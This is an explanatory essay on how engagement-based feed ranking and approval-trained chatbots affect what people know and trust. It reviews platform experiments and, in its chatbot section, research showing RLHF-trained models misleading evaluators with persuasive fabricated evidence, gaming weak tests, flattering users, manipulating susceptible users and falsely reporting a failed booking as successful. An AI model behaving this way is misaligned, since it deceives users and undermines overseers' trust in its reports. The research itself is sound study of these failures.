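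Making feeds less hostile doesn't always reduce engagement. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down people's X feeds. After ten days, participants felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and they liked and shared posts as much as before.

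*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest experiment of this kind, with 9,386 people in six groups. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of five groups, while the sixth kept the platforms' own ranking. Two of the new rankings moved up posts with qualities such as curiosity, reasoning and compassion, and one of those also moved down posts with insults and outrage. A third substituted posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and a fourth substituted political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets, matched to the user's interests.

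Across the five groups combined, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The conflict between engagement and other goals evidently depends on the platform and on what replaces the posts people no longer see.

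News knowledge did not change. But the researchers had planned to analyse the five groups together, and only the added-news ranking was meant to teach people about current events, so the average could easily have hidden a useful gain from that ranking. If it raised knowledge by 0.1 standard deviations and the other four had no effect, the combined result would be 0.02, which is smaller than the 0.027 change in hostility between parties that the study could only just detect.

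### Effects on what people know

The evidence that engagement differs from what people say they want is fairly strong. Milli and colleagues asked the same people about both sets of tweets, and the result for political tweets is hard to explain unless the ranking was optimising for something other than what they said they wanted. The evidence that engagement ranking makes people less knowledgeable is much weaker.

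| Change to the feed | Time or activity | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order (Guess and colleagues) | Down | No significant change |
| No reshares on Facebook (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics) | Down | Lower |
| Five alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X | No significant change |

Knowledge did not rise in any of these tests when researchers replaced or weakened a design that increases engagement, and in one it fell. Leaving Facebook altogether also seems to reduce knowledge. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, had people deactivate their accounts during the 2022 French presidential election. The participants were happier but knew less about politics. Because the experiment removed the whole service, it can't show whether they would have learned more from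 Facebook if its feed were ranked differently.

These knowledge tests also don't measure how well people understand particular posts. A quiz about the week's events measures whether people came across the news anywhere, including on television or in conversation. If someone read five posts about a new voting law and misunderstood all of them, the quiz would not show it unless it included a question about that law. In Trexler's experiment, the way an article was written affected what readers could recall about it minutes later. A feed could reduce recall of many articles this way without changing scores on a general news quiz, and it could also expose people to enough news to offset those losses.

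The evidence on trust is mostly indirect. The audits show which sources gained or lost visibility, which matters because people can't rely on a source they never see. But a ranking that shows fewer posts from the BBC doesn't necessarily make users trust the BBC less, or trust the sources that replace it more.

### Authors, friends and changing algorithms

The chronological timeline is an imperfect baseline for auditing Twitter's ranked feed because ranking also affects what appears in it. Users found some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, and people who tweet have had years to learn what the formula rewards. If they have become angrier as a result, the anger appears in both timelines, and comparing the two understates ranking's effect on it. Milli and colleagues raise both points. Their participants also read and rated every tweet, whereas in ordinary use they would have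 scrolled past many of them.

Field experiments have the same limitation, because both groups see posts by authors who write for the usual ranking. The experiments can test whether ranking selects worse posts from those available, but not whether it changes what authors write, as Immorlica and colleagues argue.

A similar problem is that people who see no reshares may still hear the news from friends who do. That would make the effect of removing reshares look smaller than it would be if Facebook removed them for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce hostility more if a platform adopted them, because people writing posts would adapt and the change would reach phones, whereas their extension worked only on desktop computers.

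Platforms can also change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers, as Gauthier and colleagues note. This is a particular worry around an election. If a company temporarily demotes dubious posts for everyone, the ranked feed in the experiment will contain fewer of them than usual, making everyday ranking look better than it is. Even an accurate result may soon be out of date because the platform has changed its formula. X has changed its owner, its name and the weight it gives replies since shortly before Milli and colleagues began collecting tweets. Companies' own long-running tests are among the few ways to follow the effects of such changes over years.

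## What platforms' own tests have found

Technology companies run thousands of experiments on their users, some lasting years, but the public usually learns about them in fragments. Companies choose which results to announce. The documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook in 2021 contain less flattering results, but journalists have mostly reported the parts they found newsworthy. A few more have come out through court cases, such as a 2023 lawsuit by Massachusetts that quotes internal Meta documents.

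The workshop report by Cunningham and colleagues brings much of this material together. Its 18 participants spent a day discussing a list of propositions about ranking, and the authors then matched each proposition with public evidence. Staff from rival companies often agreed, which is some reassurance. But the report doesn't name the companies behind the private claims, so outsiders can't check them. Many of the public results are given as a single percentage with no margin of error.

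### A search engine that got worse

A bug in an experiment once caused Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to show some users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so by these measures the bug looked like a success.

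People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked on more ads, which had become more useful relative to the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

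A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't help to judge a change. Queries per session should generally fall if people find answers faster, although they also fall when people give up. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to judge experiments.

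Some invented numbers show how the parts can move in opposite directions:

| Search results | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Poor | 9.5 | 2.4 | 22.8 |

A company that counted queries would choose the poor results, and one that counted sessions would choose the good ones.

Platforms still can't tell from sessions per user whether someone believes a wrong answer. A person might look up the safe dose of a medicine, read the wrong figure in the first result and leave after one quick query. They may come back just as often as someone who read the right figure.

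Kohavi and colleagues also describe a change that slowed Bing slightly after each click, yet seemed to make people click more. The likely explanation is that tracking software misses some clicks when a page closes quickly, and the delay let it record more of them. Measured engagement can therefore rise even when people's behaviour hasn't changed.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube also counted failed attempts as successes, because each video a viewer opened added a click even if it disappointed them. The company gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who opens one video after another that promises the match but shows a fan talking about it. In 2012 YouTube began to use watch time in its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long term, but they don't say by how much.

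Watch time helps counter misleading titles because people leave when a video isn't what they expected. But it has the same weakness as dwell time, since a clear three-minute explanation gets less of it than a muddled ten-minute one. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but hadn't settled on how it would work. The company also surveys viewers and counts watch time as "valued" only if they give the video four or five stars.

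In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to rank them lower. According to Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. YouTube reported only a rise of 0.5% over two and a half months. Both accounts could be right, if an early loss turned into a gain of the same size, or one may have the figure wrong. If the early loss was real, a launch test of one or two weeks would probably have counted against a change that later increased viewing.

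YouTube says it has seen no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average than others. For example, flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. But YouTube began to rank borderline videos lower in 2019, so their view counts partly reflect that change. By contrast, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people on his platform engage more with a post the closer it comes to the limit of what the company allows, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it.

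### Facebook without its quality penalties

Most large platforms include quality terms in their ranking formulas, and Facebook tested the value of its ranking penalties by removing them. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) describes one such penalty. Staff reviewed thousands of headlines and marked those that withheld information or misled the reader, such as one claiming that apples are bad for you when the article was about eating too many. Software then identified phrases that were common in these headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does. Facebook used this software to lower the rank of links from sites and pages that often posted clickbait.

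A random group of users got a feed with fewer quality terms. After a month they were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the biggest effects came from removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. But after two years, the same group was less active than users with the normal feed. The two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and the workshop report doesn't give the size of the difference.

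If the result is right, Facebook had a commercial reason to keep the penalties, but few of its teams would have seen the benefit in their own figures. Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, interviewed Ravi Iyer, who co-wrote the workshop report and had spent about four and a half years at Meta. Iyer said it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current figures will be good in two years. A team whose goals cover six to twelve months might never get credit for the benefit.

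The fall in activity can't be attributed to comprehension alone, because several quality terms changed at once and a page covered in advertisements is irritating whether or not the article is accurate. The test compared how active people were and did not measure what they believed after reading the headlines.

### How people learn to ignore poor advertisements

Google's research on search advertising helps explain why such effects take so long to appear. People who see or click on poor ads gradually become less willing to click on any ads, which Google calls "ads blindness", while good ads gradually make them more willing.

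This learning is hard to measure because it is usually much smaller than the immediate effect of showing different ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a method that shows two groups different ads for about three months and then shows both the same ads. Any difference in how often they click during this second period must come from what they learned earlier. To track the learning as it happens, Google also shows one group's ads each day to a fresh random set of people, who don't have that group's months of experience with them.

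*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that people became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before. Quality meant how relevant an ad was and how good a page it led to. Across ten changes to the ads system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Suppose a company shows more ads and at once earns 10% more, but people eventually become 15% less likely to click. If the learning follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 40 days, the change in revenue after t days is:

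1.10 × [1 − 0.15 × (1 − e^(−t/40))] − 1

| Days since the change | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | +10% |
| 14 | +5.1% |
| 37 | About the same |
| 90 | −4.8% |
| Eventually | −6.5% |

This change would pass a two-week test, but it loses money from the sixth week on. Google used its long-term studies to justify cutting the number of ads on mobile searches by about half over two years. Google reports that the cut was good for both users and the business.

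This test comes closer to measuring well-placed trust than any other that companies have published. People relied on the ads more when earlier ones had been useful and less when they hadn't. But people find out within seconds whether an ad was useful, so there is no reason to expect them to learn as reliably from false claims.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Hohnhold and colleagues caution that experiments on users can't capture how advertisers or publishers respond to a change. Advertisers' and publishers' responses mattered a great deal when Facebook overhauled its feed in 2018. Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used leaked documents to show a less public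 motive, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared people might eventually leave.

The new goal was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted these points according to how the people involved knew each other.

These points didn't depend on whether a comment was friendly. One BuzzFeed list, about things that white people say, received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and every share came without text, the list would have earned

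16,000 × 30 + 13,000 × 5 = 545,000 points

before any multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. He had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed relied on Facebook for traffic, but political parties in several countries told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Authors in Immorlica and colleagues' model likewise write whatever the formula rewards.

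Facebook's own measures of the change point in different directions:

| Measure | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Down | Hagey and Horwitz |
| Daily users | Mostly up | Hagey and Horwitz |
| Repeated user surveys, summer 2018 | Many felt their feeds had got worse | Hagey and Horwitz |
| Users giving the highest satisfaction rating, compared with a holdout | Up 0.5% | Cunningham and colleagues |
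| General well-being of 100,000 people, compared with a holdout | No difference | Cunningham and colleagues |

The survey results may conflict because a holdout can't detect a decline that affects everyone, such as one caused by angrier posts from publishers. It is also possible that users disliked the change, or that a year of bad press about Facebook affected their answers.

Some of the overhaul seems to have worked as intended. According to an internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and more meaningful to users. The trouble came mostly from reshares, where Facebook's researchers found unusually high levels of misinformation and violent material. The formula boosted posts that were likely to draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Facebook tested a weaker version of this boost for political and health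 posts, found that less false content spread, and adopted the change in spring 2020.

A team then proposed applying the change, which was meant to reduce falsehoods, more widely. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had begun as a proxy for valuable conversation, but by this point a drop in it could block such a change. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the feed's engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

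Reducing false posts doesn't necessarily leave people better informed. In the 2020 academic experiment that removed all reshares, users saw less content from untrustworthy sources but also knew less about the news. Facebook's tests of the weaker boost measured the spread of false content, so they could have missed a similar drop in news knowledge.

### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020) that people were more likely to consider a post bad if it had reached many users. An internal analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found the pattern especially among the top 1% or 2% of posts by reach.

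The question is imprecise, since a user might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world when they mean the massacre itself. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the wording because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation, which would make the finding more relevant to accuracy but less independent of those measures. The pattern also does not prove that the ranking formula favours bad posts, since posts about politics may spread further and annoy more people.

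Facebook's engineers trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, and ranked those posts lower. Users saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The engineers then tried a milder penalty on a larger set of posts. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first test, but they didn't visit less often, and Facebook approved this version.

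Bing had chosen essentially this measure, visits, as its safeguard against poor results, but at Facebook it counted against the stronger penalty. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

Just after the 2020 US election, Facebook also temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers. Mainstream outlets such as CNN became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. This happened during the academic experiment with chronological feeds, so it probably made the ranked feed look better in that comparison than it normally would have.

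### Chronological feeds and retention

The case for engagement ranking rests on some very long tests. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Twitter began in June 2016. Twitter randomly assigned 1% of accounts to a chronological timeline and 4% to a comparison group with the ranked timeline. New accounts joined at random when people created them, and accounts stayed in their group for as long as they existed. People in the ranked group could temporarily switch the ranking off and still count as ranked, which would tend to make the difference between the groups look smaller.

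| Test | Effect of a chronological or mostly chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Twitter, long-running holdout | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |
| Facebook, 2018 | 3% less time after ten days, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time over three months |

The figures in the table measure activity, and people can be less active without leaving. On retention, Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking typically raises the number of daily users by 1% to 9% in the long run. The true effect may be larger, because each person who stays gives their friends a reason to stay.

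These tests compare whole systems, so some of the gain may come from something other than predicted engagement. The ranked feeds also take quality into account, and the chronological ones often keep some filters for bad content.

The Twitter holdout also shows how a company can report an improvement while people see more of what it wants to reduce. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, looked at insults and similar posts that don't quite break the rules. Such posts made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one, but people with the ranked timeline saw more posts altogether. Cunningham and colleagues put the share about 8% higher in the chronological group. That group saw 38% fewer posts, so it would see 0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67 times as many abusive ones. People with the ranked timeline would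 therefore see about one and a half times as many as the chronological group.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a more recent test on a large Indian platform, in which about 1% of users got posts drawn at random from everything in their language. These users saw less toxic content, especially those most interested in it, but they also used the platform less. Random posts are a low standard to beat, so the drop in use is better evidence that people value personalisation than that they value engagement ranking in particular.

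Feeds have also changed since most of these tests. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), 39.0% of the posts Americans viewed in their Facebook feeds in the first quarter of 2026 were recommendations from sources they had no connection to. A chronological feed of friends and followed accounts would leave out all of these, so switching to one today might have a very different effect from the switch in 2018.

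### How engagement ranking can raise retention and lower quality

Ranking by engagement can beat a chronological feed and still lose to a feed that also takes account of quality. Suppose a feed has room for one post, and there are four to choose from:

| Invented post | Chance of a click | Effect on return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Clear report on the user's favourite team | 0.30 | +3 |
| Teasing headline about the same team | 0.35 | +1 |
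| Clear report on a sport the user ignores | 0.05 | 0 |
| Teasing headline about that sport | 0.12 | −2 |

A chronological feed might show any of the four, for an average effect on return visits of +0.5. Ranking by clicks helps by finding the right team but does harm by preferring the teasing headline, and its effect is +1. If the company subtracts 0.1 from the score of every teasing headline, the clear report on that team ranks first and the effect rises to +3, although the chance of a click falls from 0.35 to 0.30.

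But a platform that cares about retention won't remove every kind of bad post. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as scams and misleading headlines, from "sensitive" content, such as abuse and extreme partisanship. Reducing low-quality content usually raises retention, while reducing sensitive content often lowers it, though typically by 0.1% or less. This would explain why Facebook's clickbait penalty eventually benefited the company but its strong penalty for posts that were bad for the world did not.

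Misinformation can belong to both groups. Discovering a falsehood may put readers off a platform, but many falsehoods concern politics or vaccines and support what readers already believe. If Cunningham is right, a company that cares about retention has a good reason to remove a false headline about a celebrity, but a much weaker one to remove a lie about political opponents that flatters the reader.

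### Why companies rarely test comprehension

Cunningham suggests two reasons why platforms were slow to address even quality. Predicting clicks is a well-defined technical problem, while judging quality is open-ended, and some engineers consider it paternalistic. Companies also fear accusations of political bias. In 2020 Facebook told its feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to talk about users' preferences instead.

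Users' preferences are a poor guide on matters of fact. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video that claims the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore relies on human raters, who consider whether a video delivers what it promises and the expertise and reputation behind it. But the raters assess only the video, and viewers can still misunderstand an excellent one. Facebook has asked users whether posts help them understand political issues, but their answers reflect how well they think they understand.

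The 2020 academic experiments tested knowledge, but few others have. Platforms can survey enough people to do so. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about their well-being to evaluate the 2018 overhaul. If it had split them evenly between the new feed and the holdout group and given them a short knowledge test, it could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations.

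## Chatbots trained on user approval

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot writes its own answers, and companies train it partly on whether people approve of them. This training should improve both comprehension and well-placed trust if people approve only of accurate, clear answers, but it will also produce more flattery and convincing mistakes if people approve of those.

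### From ratings to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people would like a new answer. The chatbot then writes many practice answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies rely on a reward model because paying people to judge every practice answer would be slow and expensive. They can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free.

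A reward model usually gives each answer a score, and the scores have to fit this rule:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to a plain one 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores 0.405 higher. Training normally also penalises the chatbot for drifting away from its original behaviour, and the strength of that penalty, β, determines how much the small difference matters. The best balance between score and penalty multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.405/β). For a chatbot that originally flattered people half the time, this gives:

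| Penalty β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

A chatbot can therefore come to show a behaviour almost all the time even if raters only mildly prefer it, as long as nothing else in the reward penalises it.

RLHF resembles ranking by clicks, since in both cases a model predicts how people will react and the system favours the output with the best predicted reaction. A rating is better informed than a click because the rater has read the answer, but a rater who doesn't know the right answer can only judge whether the response looks right.

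The larger difference is who writes the content. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, human authors learn what a ranking formula rewards and write more of it. RLHF makes that adjustment directly in the chatbot, affecting every answer it gives. A chatbot can also write something different for each user.

### Conversation length and return visits

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests at Chai, an early companion app where people chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The method was halfway between ranking a feed and RLHF. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to show without changing the chatbot itself.

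Chai took most of its training labels from its logs. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. The company gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
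|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations did the least for retention, so a team choosing among the three by conversation length would have picked the wrong one for its business. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, too small to explain the gap between the first two rows.

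About 84% of the explicit star ratings were the maximum, and a reward model trained to predict a maximum rating lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be due to chance. Conversation length also depended on things other than the replies, and fell by 3% when Chai added a one-second delay.

These measures are reasonable for Chai because it offers entertainment. They would be much worse targets for a chatbot that people consult for facts, because a clear answer often ends the conversation.

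### Convincing people without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

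People then judged the outputs without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after the training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
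|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from users' general comparisons of chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple automatic tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the outputs more often after training, although the outputs were hardly any more accurate. In the first reading test, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

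The evaluators were no less careful after the training, but the models' outputs had changed. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them more. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. Afterwards, they were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more persuasive. The trained programming model's code was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tend to try. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, and its mistake was easy to find.

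The programming result is less direct evidence about approval, because the reward came from automatic tests. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to imitate the students, who mostly checked programs with a few simple inputs. The time limits also matter, since people with more time would presumably catch more errors. On the other hand, most chatbot users earn no bonus for checking answers. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the harm came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning in general.

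Competition for an audience might create similar pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played 20 audience members who compared messages in pairs, and the training reinforced the message most of them preferred. In the version shown here, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate AI model then checked the messages against the product descriptions, biographies and news articles they were based on.

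| Model and type of content | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

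False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou report the largest increase as 188.6% in their abstract, which sounds more dramatic than a rise from about 2 posts in 100 to 5. For elections, they pair the gain in votes from one model, Llama, with the increase in disinformation from another, Qwen. In the second row, Llama became more popular while making fewer false claims, so popularity and truthfulness don't always conflict.

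Some of the false claims were small. One news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. A reader could not notice this without opening the article.

El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. So the gain in appeal carried over to real people in that case. The test did not measure whether the pitches led them to believe anything false.

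### Treating susceptible users differently

Bad advice that pleases only a few users can still raise a chatbot's average approval if the chatbot uses what people tell it about themselves to give that advice only to those users. Suppose that encouraging someone's drug habit raises approval by 60 points among 2% of users and lowers it by 20 points among the other 98%. Encouraging everyone would change average approval by 0.02 × 60 − 0.98 × 20 = −18.4 points. Encouraging only the 2% would raise it by 1.2 points.

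Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a chatbot trained on user approval can learn to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who reward it for doing so. They used language models to play users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeatedly retrained a chatbot on their ratings. In one setting, the users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but some, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings to encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still advising the others appropriately.

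In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and after training the chatbot told them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

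Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement) mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same on these tests as the original. This makes sense because the test questions didn't contain the personal details that triggered the harmful answers.

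All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice, so it can't show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority react this way. That seems plausible for therapy-like conversations, and in the booking example anyone could be fooled, because users couldn't see the failure.

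### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users. The company began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

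The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes concerned users' saved memories and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. The episode therefore does not isolate the effect of the ratings, though OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

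OpenAI's automated tests before release looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Because the user test measured whether people liked the answers, it was poorly suited to detecting sycophantic answers that people liked. A feed company's launch test has the same weakness.

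By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Using long-term satisfaction would help with flattery that people come to regret, but it would not help with mistakes they never discover.

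User approval is only one of the things OpenAI says it rewards. The others include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether they follow the company's published rules for its models. But OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights or explain what the primary reward signal measures. X's published weights at least let outsiders see how much a predicted reply counts compared with a like. Outsiders can test a chatbot for flattery, but they can't tell from its answers which reward produced the flattery.

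Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that commercial pressure pushes chatbots in the same direction as user ratings. Usage-based prices and retention targets reward a company when people keep talking to its chatbot, even if they would be better off stopping. More important results, such as whether someone later regrets a decision, are hard to train on for the same reasons that return visits to a feed are.

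### Where the pressure to agree comes from

If human raters clearly preferred answers that agreed with the user, RLHF would be an obvious cause of sycophancy. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for this preference in three public datasets. An AI grader scored each answer from 0, a strong challenge to the user's claim, to 6, an explicit endorsement. It also judged whether the claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. The grader matched the majority view of three human judges in 92% of 299 test cases.

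| Dataset | Who made the comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers asking their own questions | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider the preference weak, and much of it appeared where agreement was appropriate. When users made wrong moral claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The preference for agreeable answers seems to depend heavily on who rates them and what the raters think their job is.

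Even a weak preference for agreement can still be harmful. Among the pairs that differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is close to the earlier example, where training could turn a 60% preference into flattery 98% of the time. Whether this happens depends on whether the reward model learns to favour agreement only when users are right or to favour it in general. The datasets alone can't show which it will learn.

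Companies also use AI models as judges and give them written instructions about what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable-sounding values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it, so the result shows only that well-meant instructions can cause sycophancy.

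The largest effect came after training. The study gave 14 models the same messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular user. Placing that user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by seven points. Even an earlier conversation with a different person increased it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. This fits OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse. A company could therefore fix its ratings and still have a chatbot that flatters the users it has the most information about.

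### What flattery does to the people who receive it

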